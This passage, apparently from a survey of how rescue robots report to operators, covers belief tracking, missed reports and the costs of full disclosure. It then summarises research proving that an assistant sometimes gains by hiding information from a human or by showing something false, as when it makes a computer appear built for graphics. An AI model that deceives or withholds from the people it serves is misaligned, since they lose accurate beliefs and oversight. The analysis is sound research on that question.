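Natarajan and colleagues then built a robot that learns how likely each person is to comply. It starts with a rough guess and updates it after every intervention. For instance, if the robot starts by treating all rates as equally likely and a person complies with two of six interventions, it estimates a rate of (2 + 1)/(6 + 2), or about 38%. In a pilot with six people, teams with this robot scored higher than teams whose robot followed fixed rules or was deliberately unhelpful. Six people are too few for a statistical test, and Natarajan and colleagues didn't report one.

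A search robot could use the same method to learn how often its reports change what the operator does, but the operator's actions don't always show what they believe. An operator might believe that a corridor is blocked and still send the medics that way because a crew with cutting equipment is already there.

None of these experiments measured people's probabilities both before and after a robot's report, so none tests Jeffrey's rule directly. The closest evidence is from the relevance study by Warstadt and colleagues, in which people sometimes rated an answer relevant without changing their estimate. In a simple direct test, participants would see a map, give a probability for each room, read "6% chance of a person in room 3" from a robot with a known record, and give their probabilities again. Their answers would show how much weight they gave the report and whether they rescaled the other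 rooms' probabilities in proportion, as the rule requires.

### How one missed report can hide a victim

A wrong estimate can do more harm the longer the robot relies on it. Suppose the robot sent three reports while establishing that the person is in room 2 of the damaged building, and the operator missed the first one.

| Report | Robot's estimate of the operator's belief (rooms 1, 2, 3, 4) | Operator's actual belief (rooms 1, 2, 3, 4) |
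|---|---|---|
| "Not in room 1" (missed) | 0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 |
| "Not in room 3" | 0, 1/2, 0, 1/2 | 1/3, 1/3, 0, 1/3 |
| "Not in room 4" | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0, 0 |

The robot calculates that the operator now knows the person is in room 2, but the operator still thinks room 1 is just as likely. The robot never sends the report "in room 2" because, by its calculation, the report would reduce no uncertainty and improve no decision. This happens whether the robot uses the entropy score or a measure based on the team's results.

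If the operator misses one report in ten at random, the chance of missing at least one of these three is 27%. If the medics then choose the wrong room half the time, losing 10 minutes when they do, the expected delay is at least 1.3 minutes, more than enough to justify one short message naming the room.

A robot can make this calculation only if its model allows for reports that don't get through. Buehler and Weisswange's robot does something similar by keeping a probability distribution over the beliefs the person might hold instead of a single best guess. This takes a lot of computation, even though they simplify it by treating the position, the door and the goal as independent. A remedy that needs less computation is for the operator to acknowledge important reports, or for the robot to state its conclusion ("the person is in room 2") as well as the latest step towards it.

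A robot that overestimates what the operator knows may fail to report a victim, which is worse than the few unnecessary reports it would send if it underestimated. For urgent facts, a designer should therefore make the robot assume that the operator knows less than the robot would infer from its log.

### Whether to report everything instead

A robot that reports everything never withholds a finding because it wrongly believes the operator already knows it. Pynadath and Tambe proved that no policy does better when messages take no time or other resources, but an operator needs time to read them. If the robot has a new finding every 5 seconds and the operator takes 5 seconds to read each one, the operator needs an hour to read the reports from an hour's search.

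As a compromise, a robot can make everything it has found available but interrupt only for what matters. MARBLE's robots did roughly the first part of this by broadcasting their full list of finds. A rescue robot's operator could search such a list when an unexpected question came up, and the list would fill gaps left by a missed message.

Even so, an operator can miss available information, just as MARBLE's busy supervisor overlooked some objects. A full log can also make the operator's beliefs harder to estimate, because the robot no longer knows which of several hundred entries the operator has read. The console would have to record which entries the operator opened.

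### When an assistant gains by hiding something

*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) proves that hiding information isn't always a sign of bad motives or poor design, which weakens the case for full disclosure. A partially observable assistance game is a two-player Dec-POMDP in which a human and an AI assistant share the same reward, but only the human knows the preferences that determine it.

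An assistant's action interferes with the human's observations if another available action would have given the human a more informative signal, with the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward. One signal is more informative than another if someone who doesn't know the true state could produce the second from the first, perhaps by adding random noise, but couldn't produce the first from the second. If sending a message lowers the immediate reward, a robot that stays silent to spare the operator isn't interfering in this sense, because sending the message and staying silent bring different rewards.

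In the main example, a user looks at a list of ten versions of a piece of software. Only some are available, and only some of those will work with the user's other programs. The assistant knows which ones work but can't tell the user; it can only hide entries. Its best policy is to hide the versions that won't work and let the user pick from the rest. A robot could do the same by removing impassable corridors from an operator's map.

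Hiding any single entry, considered alone, makes the list less informative. But a user who knows the assistant's policy learns more from the shortened list than from the full one, because the shortened list shows which versions work. Emmons and colleagues therefore give a second definition of interference that covers the whole policy. They also consider naive humans, who take what they see at face value. When naive humans' choices can't affect the state of the world, they pick the option with the best immediate reward instead of using the choice as a signal.

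| Conditions | What Emmons and colleagues prove |
|---|---|
| The assistant has no private information: the human's observations determine its own | Some optimal pair of policies has no interfering actions |
| The assistant has private information and no separate channel for sending it | In some games, every optimal pair includes interfering actions, even with a naive human |
| The assistant can send the human unlimited free messages | Some optimal pair has no interfering actions |
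| Any game, judged by whole policies | Some optimal pair has no interference at the policy level |
| The human acts naively and has no separate channel for stating preferences | In some games, every optimal pair interferes at both levels, even if the assistant has no private information or can send free messages |
| Free messages in both directions | Some optimal pair has no interference at either level, even with a naive human |
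| The human chooses with random errors | For any rate of error in the model, some game makes interference at both levels optimal, even if neither side has private information |

The fifth row is the most troubling. In its example, a user is choosing between two computers that are both built for ordinary processing. To learn which kind the user prefers, the assistant makes one look as though it were built for graphics. It then uses the answer to make a better choice for the user later. The assistant is showing the user something false, not just leaving something out, and the user would probably object on finding out.

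The last row seems closest to an overloaded operator. A user must choose between two settings. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. A long manual gives the exact values, while a short summary says only which setting is better, so a user who reads the summary expects the better setting to be worth 4. The user picks each setting with a probability proportional to $e^{\beta U}$, where $U$ is the setting's expected value. With $\beta = 1$, the summary leads to an average reward of 3.93 and the manual to 3.86, so the assistant should hide the manual.

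The gain is under 2%. It arises because people in this model make more mistakes when two options are close in value, and the summary hides the cases where they are close. Emmons and colleagues explain the example partly by saying that the long manual is easier to misread, but the calculation doesn't include that effect. It shows that withholding information can help someone who makes errors, but it doesn't show a benefit for someone short of time, because none of the gain comes from saving the user any reading.

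Their simulation shows when hiding options is worthwhile. A person chooses among five products, each worth the sum of two numbers. The person sees the first number for every product, and the assistant sees the second for some of them. The assistant can hide products but can't speak. When it saw none of the second numbers, each product it hid lowered the average reward. The more it knew, the more it gained from hiding products, until hiding left too much of the person's knowledge unused. When the person chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding all but one product, in effect making the choice itself.

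A search robot with a radio has less need to hide anything, because it can say "the north corridor is blocked" instead of deleting the corridor from the map. Emmons and colleagues doubt that communication removes the problem in practice, because messages take people time and effort, and people may misunderstand them.

They also prove that a person who knows the assistant's policy and how the situation works can still form accurate probabilities when the assistant interferes, though with more uncertainty. An operator should therefore know the robot's rule for leaving things out and be able to switch it off. If the operator knows that the robot reports a blocked corridor only when it is on the medics' route, they can tell that silence about the east corridor doesn't mean the corridor is clear.
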